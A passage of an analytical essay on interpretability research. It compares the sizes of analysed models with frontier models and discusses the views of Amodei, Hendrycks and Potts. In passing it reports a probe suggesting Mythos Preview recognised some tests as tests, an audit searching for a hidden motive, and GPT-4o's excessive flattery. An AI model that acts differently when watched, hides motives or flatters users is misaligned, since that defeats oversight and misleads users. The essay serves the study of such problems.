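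Each of these circuits explains one narrow behaviour, and other abilities are spread across more neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of these neurons represent something related to the fact. In Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons chosen by their labels steered models about as well as trained methods did and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. But they were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, as dictionary features were in DeepMind's test on Gemma 2.

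## Whether the gap has narrowed

By size alone, the gap has nearly closed. When Olah's team published its work on InceptionV1 in 2020, the largest language model of that year had about 26,000 times as many parameters. Cammarata's neuron results of October 2026 extended to Kimi K3, and the largest rumoured model was 3.6 times as large. The table lists the main cases and how much each analysis covered.

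| Year | Model | Parameters | Depth | Share covered | Largest frontier model then | Size ratio | Release lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | InceptionV1 | 6.8 million | Circuits, some neurons | About 30% of neurons "quite well" | GPT-3, 175 billion | 26,000 | 5.5 years |
| 2022 | GPT-2 small | 117 million | Circuit | 26 of 144 heads, one kind of sentence | PaLM, 540 billion | 4,600 | 3 years 9 months |
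| 2023 | Addition network | 226,000 | Whole network | Nearly everything | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.4 million | Trained for the study |
| 2023 | Chinchilla | 70 billion | Circuit | Last step of one task | GPT-4, 1.8 trillion (rumoured) | 26 | 16 months |
| 2023 | One-layer model | About 13 million | Dictionary | 79 to 94.5% of the layer's effect | GPT-4 | 140,000 | Trained for the study |
| 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Undisclosed | Dictionary | One layer, at least 65% of variance | GPT-4 | 4.5 to 18 | 78 days |
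| 2024 | GPT-4 | Undisclosed | Dictionary | One layer, worth 10% of training compute | GPT-4 | 1 | 15 months |
| 2024 | Gemma 2 9B | 9 billion | Dictionary | Every layer | GPT-4 | 200 | 1 month |
| 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Undisclosed | Circuit | Single prompts, a quarter of those tried | Grok 3, 3 trillion | Over 7 | 5 months |
| 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | Dictionary | One layer, quality not reported | Grok 3 | 4.5 | Under a year |
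| 2025 | Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | Dictionary | Every layer | Grok 4, 3 trillion | 110 | 9 months |
| 2025–26 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 1 trillion | Dictionary | One layer, quality not reported | Grok 4 | 3 | Under a year |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Undisclosed | Reading, one circuit | One layer, one completion | Claude Mythos, 10 trillion (rumoured) | About 3 | About zero |
| 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Undisclosed | Reading | Selected transcripts | Claude Mythos | 1 | About zero |
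| 2026 | Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Labelled neurons | Not reported | GPT-6 Astra, 10 trillion (rumoured) | 3.6 | 80 days |
| 2026 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 billion | Labelled neurons | Labels repair 73% of damage | GPT-6 Astra | 290 | Under a year |

The release lag is the time from a model's release to the analysis listed in the table. Other researchers had already visualised neurons in InceptionV1 and attention patterns in GPT-2, so the lags for these two models are upper limits on the time before researchers first studied their internals.

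### Ratios and growth rates

The ratios for InceptionV1, GPT-2 small, Chinchilla and Kimi K3 are

$$\frac{175\times10^{9}}{6.8\times10^{6}}\approx 26{,}000,\quad \frac{540\times10^{9}}{117\times10^{6}}\approx 4{,}600,\quad \frac{1.8\times10^{12}}{70\times10^{9}}\approx 26,\quad \frac{10\times10^{12}}{2.8\times10^{12}}\approx 3.6$$

Even a disclosed size can be ambiguous. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) gives GPT-2 small 124 million parameters, which would make the ratio 4,400. *Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (2025) gives it 85 million, which matches the parameter count of the layers without the embedding and would make the ratio 6,400. These differences are small on a logarithmic scale.

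The choice of date matters more. The first article on InceptionV1's circuits came out about two months before GPT-3. If InceptionV1 is compared with GPT-2 instead, the starting ratio is only about 220, and the gap widened about twentyfold, to 4,600 in 2022, before narrowing.

From InceptionV1 to Kimi K3, the size of the largest analysed model grew about sevenfold per year. After GPT-3, the size of the largest frontier model grew 1.6-fold per year if Kimi K3 is now the largest, or 1.9-fold if GPT-6 Astra has 10 trillion parameters. Frontier models had grown much faster before. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* found that model size grew about eightfold per year (0.9 orders of magnitude) between 2018 and 2022, compared with about 1.3-fold per year (0.1 orders of magnitude) in the decades before.

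If that eightfold growth had continued from GPT-3, the largest model of late 2026 would have about 80 quadrillion parameters. The ratio for a model of Kimi K3's size would then be 29,000, slightly worse than InceptionV1's. That is an extreme extrapolation, and Epoch found no growth over the same years among models above 70 billion parameters. If growth had continued at the slower pace from GPT-3 to GPT-4, the largest model would have about 34 trillion parameters and the ratio would be 12. Measured against either trend, part of the narrowing comes from slower growth at the frontier, not from progress in interpretability.

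Frontier models may continue to grow slowly. Erdil calculated in 2024 that existing chips could serve a model with 100 trillion parameters for about $3,000 per million tokens. He guessed that most customers would do better with a model of 1 to 10 trillion parameters that reasons for longer, because the larger model would cost nearly as much as hiring a person.

Most of the narrowing happened early. The ratio fell from 26,000 to 26 by July 2023 and to 1 by June 2024, when OpenAI published its dictionary for GPT-4. A ratio of 1 means the size gap has closed, so any progress since then has to be in how much of a model researchers explain.

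### The same series at each depth

The table of cases mixes complete explanations with one-word labels. Separated by depth, the ratios look quite different.

| Depth of analysis | 2020–2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 2.4 million | – | – | 1.5 million, if the retrained InceptionV1 counts |
| Circuit | 26,000, then 4,600, then 26 | – | Over 7 | About 3 |
| Dictionary or neuron labels, every layer | 140,000 | 200 | 110 | 290 |
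| Dictionary or neuron labels, part of the model | – | 1 | 3 to 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Reading of activations | – | – | – | 1 |

Model size has almost stopped mattering for reading activations. Fireworks AI, a company that runs open models for customers, applied the Jacobian lens to both Qwen3.5-9B and Kimi K3, which is about 300 times as large, using ten examples that Anthropic had released. Linear probes also work on the largest models. According to Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic used one on Mythos Preview, and the results suggested that the model recognised 8 to 17% of tests as tests.

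Single-layer dictionaries reached frontier-sized models in 2024 and have stayed near that size. For dictionaries that cover every layer, the gap has not clearly narrowed since then. Frontier models were 200 times the size of Gemma 2 9B. Astra is 290 times the size of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B if it has the rumoured 10 trillion parameters, while Kimi K3, whose size is disclosed, is 80 times as large. Whether the gap has widened or narrowed therefore depends on Astra's unconfirmed size.

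The gap has narrowed most in the circuit series, but the circuits cover less and less. The GPT-2 small circuit covers sentences from 15 templates, the Chinchilla circuit covers mainly the last step of one task, the Claude 3.5 Haiku circuits each cover one prompt, and the Opus 4.6 circuit covers a single completion. Nobody has published an analysis of any of the large models in the table with the same range of inputs and the same tests as the GPT-2 small analysis.

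Researchers have made the least progress on understanding whole networks. If Cammarata is right that he mostly understands his retrained InceptionV1, the largest understood network is now thirty times the size of the addition network. Frontier models grew about eighteenfold over the same period, so the ratio of frontier size to understood size has fallen from 2.4 million to 1.5 million. But Cammarata has mainly shown that the neurons have recognisable functions, which is less than Nanda and colleagues showed for addition. If his network doesn't count, the addition network is still the largest one understood, and the ratio has risen to 44 million.

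### Release lags

The lag between a model's release and interpretability research on it has fallen at least as clearly as the size ratio. Outside researchers published the GPT-2 small circuit almost four years after the model's release. Llama Scope appeared three months after Llama 3.1. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, dates the release of Kimi K3's weights to July 27, 2026, 80 days before Cammarata's essay. Anthropic's lag for its own newest models is about zero.

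Shorter lags are less impressive when models are replaced so fast. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 100 days after those of Kimi K3, so Kimi K3 was its newest open model for only 20 days after the essay. Raschka notes that the new version has a different kind of attention in 24 of its 93 layers. Researchers would have to redo any analysis of attention in those layers. They would also need to check labels for parts whose design is unchanged, because training may have altered the weights.

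Outsiders also start from a model that is already behind. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz judged the model to be at least four months behind the best closed models, and probably six. If six months is right, adding the 80 days means Cammarata was describing a model with abilities that closed models had reached almost nine months earlier. The difference looks smaller on benchmarks. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, by codepointer, reports that Kimi K3 scored 57.1 on an independent index, where Claude Fable 5 led with 59.9.

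The lags also leave out models that nobody has analysed. The table has no cases for GPT-3, PaLM or Grok 3, although each was the largest frontier model of its time. GPT-3 is more than six years old, so counting its lag to date would raise the average considerably.

### Undisclosed sizes

Several ratios use model sizes that the developers have never published. One is the 10 trillion parameters attributed to Mythos. AInauten's *Anthropic Claude Mythos AI World's Newest Obsession a 10-Trillion Parameter* (2026) traced the figure to a report on another website and found no announcement or technical paper from Anthropic to support it. *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* (2025) still makes such a size plausible. A model runs best when it fits in the memory of one closely connected group of chips, and the groups available in 2026 can hold models about ten times as large as the 2024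 groups could.

Estimates of model size from factual knowledge don't settle whether the gap has narrowed. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* put GPT-5.5 at about 9.7 trillion parameters. When Benjamin and Lawrence reran the paper's code, they found that the code raised negative scores to zero, although the paper says it doesn't. This raises small models' scores most, because they often guess wrongly. Scores then appear to rise slowly with size, so a high score implies an enormous model. About one question in ten was also ambiguous or had a wrong answer.

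After correcting both problems, Benjamin and Lawrence estimated about 1.5 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and 1.1 trillion for Claude Opus 4.7. They don't trust these estimates either, and take the change as evidence that the method is fragile. If closed models were that small, Kimi K3 may have been the largest frontier model when it came out, with a ratio of 1.

Kimi K3's ratio is therefore between 1 and about 4. This uncertainty is small compared with a fall from 26,000, but it matters a lot for the ratios between 80 and 290 in the series that covers every layer.

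### Active parameters and the dip of 2024

Counting only active parameters narrows many of the ratios. Dataku's *AI model sizes are SHRINKING. Here's the data* (2025) estimates that GPT-4 has 280 billion active parameters, only four times as many as Chinchilla. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion for each token, fewer than GPT-3 or PaLM. By this measure, the ratio for GPT-2 small fell from 4,600 in 2022 (against PaLM) to about 890 in 2026 (against Kimi K3), although the explanation of GPT-2 small had barely changed.

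Total parameters still matter, because the experts a token skips make experiments harder. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that changing an activation in one layer can change which experts later layers select. Researchers then can't easily tell whether the activation itself or the new choice of experts affected the output. In each layer, Kimi K3's router picks 16 of 896 experts, which allows about $10^{34}$ combinations.

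The dip in frontier size affects the cases from 2024. The table gives Gemma 2 9B a ratio of 200 by comparing it with GPT-4, which was over a year old and no longer OpenAI's best model. The ratio would be 45 if the comparison were with Llama 3.1 405B, the largest new model with a disclosed size. The gap for full coverage would then have more than doubled, from 45 in 2024 to 110 for Gemma 3 27B in 2025, whereas the table shows it nearly halving.

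### Published successes and typical studies

The table includes only published successes, and a company gains more from announcing a dictionary for a trillion-parameter model than from reporting that one failed. The dictionaries for the large open models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 Thinking and Kimi K3 also have no reported measure of quality. Without them, the largest remaining dictionary is the June 2024 one for GPT-4. The published Haiku graphs have a similar bias, because they come from the quarter of prompts where the method worked.

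The table also overrepresents the largest cases. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) recorded the largest open model studied in each of 184 interpretability papers. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% used only models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%. Better open models were available by then, so the researchers suspected that engineering difficulties were part of the reason. Just loading a model with 530 billion parameters takes about a terabyte of GPU memory, spread over several machines.

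Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built a shared service that lets others run experiments remotely on models as large as Llama 3.1 405B. Their survey is from 2024, and small models have remained common in circuit research since then. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (November 2026) studies GPT-2 small and five copies trained from different random starting points. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The study required knowing how often each token occurs in the training data, which is public for Pythia.

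Frontier models were 4,600 times the size of GPT-2 small in 2022. The ratio is now 24,000 for Kimi K3, or 85,000 for a model rumoured to have 10 trillion parameters. The gap for studies of GPT-2 small has therefore widened by a factor of 5 to 18, while the gap for the largest models studied was narrowing. Studies of small models can still be the right choice, but their results now have to be extrapolated across a larger difference in size to apply to frontier models.

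### Training compute, features and connections

Training compute makes the gap look wider than parameters do, partly because larger models usually train on more text. According to jianyuh (2025), in *Read on Kimi-K2*, the original Kimi K2 has 32 billion active parameters and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which gives

$$6 \times 3.2\times10^{10} \times 1.55\times10^{13} \approx 3\times10^{24}$$

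operations. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 took more than $10^{26}$, at least 33 times as many, although it has only about three times as many parameters. Epoch also expected around 30 models above $10^{26}$ operations by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. Analysing the single largest model would leave most of these untouched, unless what researchers learn from one carries over to the others.

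Anthropic's largest dictionary grew from 131,072 features in October 2023 to 34 million in May 2024, but none of the later dictionaries in the table is larger, even though the models are. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. The 34 million features would be about 3% of a billion, and the 12 million that are alive about 1%. Nobody knows the true number of concepts, and if Cammarata is right about neurons, features may be the wrong thing to count.

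For circuits, the number of possible connections is a more direct measure of the work than the number of parameters. *Dissecting Bias in LLMs* counts 32,491 connections between the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, 810,703 in GPT-2 Large and about 1.6 million in a Llama 2 model with 6.5 billion parameters. The Llama model has nine times as many parameters as GPT-2 Large but only twice as many connections, because most of its extra parameters make each head and MLP larger. In this case, the search for important connections therefore grows more slowly than the model, but each head or MLP it finds has more parameters to explain.

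### Amodei's race

Amodei describes a race between interpretability and model capability that interpretability can win. His goal is a checkup, like an MRI scan for AI, with a high probability of revealing lying, power-seeking and other problems in a state-of-the-art model. He bet strongly that researchers would reach that goal within 5 to 10 years, between 2030 and 2035. Anthropic's aim was that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

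He worried that this could be too late, because he thought AI systems comparable to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027. He called for more research and for export controls on chips, which he hoped would give democracies a one- or two-year lead, part of which they could use for interpretability.

Amodei's main evidence was the pace of recent progress. A year before he wrote, researchers could not identify millions of concepts in a model or trace the steps of its reasoning. He also cited an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and several others found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. But he acknowledged that Anthropic had traced only a small number of circuits by hand, and he expected a model to contain millions.

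If he is right, the table should gain cases with size ratios near 1, lags of zero or less, and increasing depth. The readings of Opus 4.6 and Mythos before their release fit the first two predictions, but depth has not increased. Anthropic's interpretability team has since stopped treating a complete breakdown of models as its main goal, which makes deeper entries for the largest models less likely soon.

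However, a doctor can use an MRI scan without understanding every neuron, so shallow methods could be enough for Amodei's purpose if they were reliable, but they are not yet. In Anthropic's auditing test, an agent with a natural language autoencoder and no access to the training data found the hidden motive in at most 15% of attempts.

### Hendrycks and Hiscott on compression

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott think that trying to close the gap is the wrong goal. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they argue that researchers want a description of a huge model that is detailed but also short enough for a person to grasp. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, while a useful explanation might have to fit into a paragraph of less than a kilobyte. If that much compression were possible, they write, the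 model itself could probably have been far smaller.

Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026), so a one-kilobyte explanation would be about 1.5 billion times shorter. Any explanation that short has to leave out rare cases. Hendrycks and Hiscott consider this especially bad for safety, because a model's failures often occur in rare cases. They recommend methods that look for patterns across many neurons at once, much as meteorologists study the weather without following individual molecules.

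This implies that shallow methods will keep up with frontier models while whole-network explanations remain limited to tiny ones, and the table shows this pattern. The addition network's weights take up about a megabyte, and a few formulas describe nearly all of its behaviour.

However, most of the failures that Hendrycks and Hiscott list have little to do with size. One involves a neuron in BERT, a small language model by current standards, that seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different dataset. Another involves saliency maps, which are supposed to highlight the parts of an image that affect a classifier's output. The maps barely changed when researchers randomised some of the classifier's layers. Only the Chinchilla study involved a large model, and it didn't compare that model with a small one. These cases are better evidence that researchers accept explanations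 too easily than that large models can't be explained.

Requiring a single short explanation is also stricter than necessary. Kimi K3 has at least 250 million neurons in its experts. A 20-word label for each would come to 5 billion words, close to the length of English Wikipedia, which Goodfire puts at about 6.5 billion tokens. People could look up the labels they need, as they do with Wikipedia articles, without reading them all. It would be harder to know which labels to read together, because labels alone don't show how the model combines its neurons.

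Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, answers the argument about complexity differently in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He points out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems built by people, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists haven't given up. Researchers can record every activation and repeat any intervention exactly, which is a good reason to expect better experiments, but this does not make the resulting explanation any shorter.

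Potts concedes that interpretability had no clear success in safety. When an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing training and instructions. As far as the public knows, no analysis of the model's internals helped. If his own livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, Potts would rely mainly on adversarial testing in the near term while investing in interpretability for later. Work on Opus 4.6 has since weakened his concession somewhat, because Anthropic used readings of the model's activations to find the training examples that made it answer in the wrong language.

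### Whether completeness was always the obstacle

A third view is that size was never the main difficulty. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines the interpretability gap without reference to parameters, as the difference between what models do and what people understand about how they do it. Translating a network into a form that people can follow always loses information, and researchers can't easily measure how much because they don't understand the original. If a search of a simplified replacement model finds no mechanism for deception, the original may still contain one.

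GPT-2 small is the best evidence for this view. It runs on an ordinary computer, its weights have been public since 2019, and researchers have studied it more closely than almost any other language model, yet they still have no complete account of it. Even how it performs the well-known task of choosing between two names remains unsettled. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, the smallest set of attention heads that passes the stricter test has four heads in the original model but only two or three in the retrained copies.

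Venkatesh adds that larger models may have design features that help with analysis. In the Qwen2.5 models, the same attention heads mattered most for easy and difficult facts, while in the Pythia models the most important heads differed between the two. Most frontier models share keys and values between heads, as Qwen2.5 does, so he expects their circuits to be easier to analyse than researchers assume. However, his comparison couldn't isolate the effect of sharing.

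On this view, coverage should be low at every size, except in networks that do almost nothing, and the table shows roughly that. However, although size doesn't prevent researchers from starting an analysis, it makes finishing one harder. Gemma 3 27B needs about 20 times as many neurons per token as the smallest Gemma 3 model, so a complete account of it would presumably be much longer, even if each neuron were equally easy to label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also notes that detailed methods such as circuit discovery can require impractical amounts of computing for frontier models.

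Leo Gao's plan for a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-1 could help decide between these views. GPT-1 has 117 million parameters, according to Erdil. A complete account of an ordinary network that size would cover about 17 times as many parameters as the retrained InceptionV1 has, though a model with 10 trillion parameters would still be 85,000 times larger. If researchers succeeded and found the result usable, the argument from compression would be much weaker. If they failed despite having all the computing power they could use, the size of frontier models could hardly be the main obstacle.
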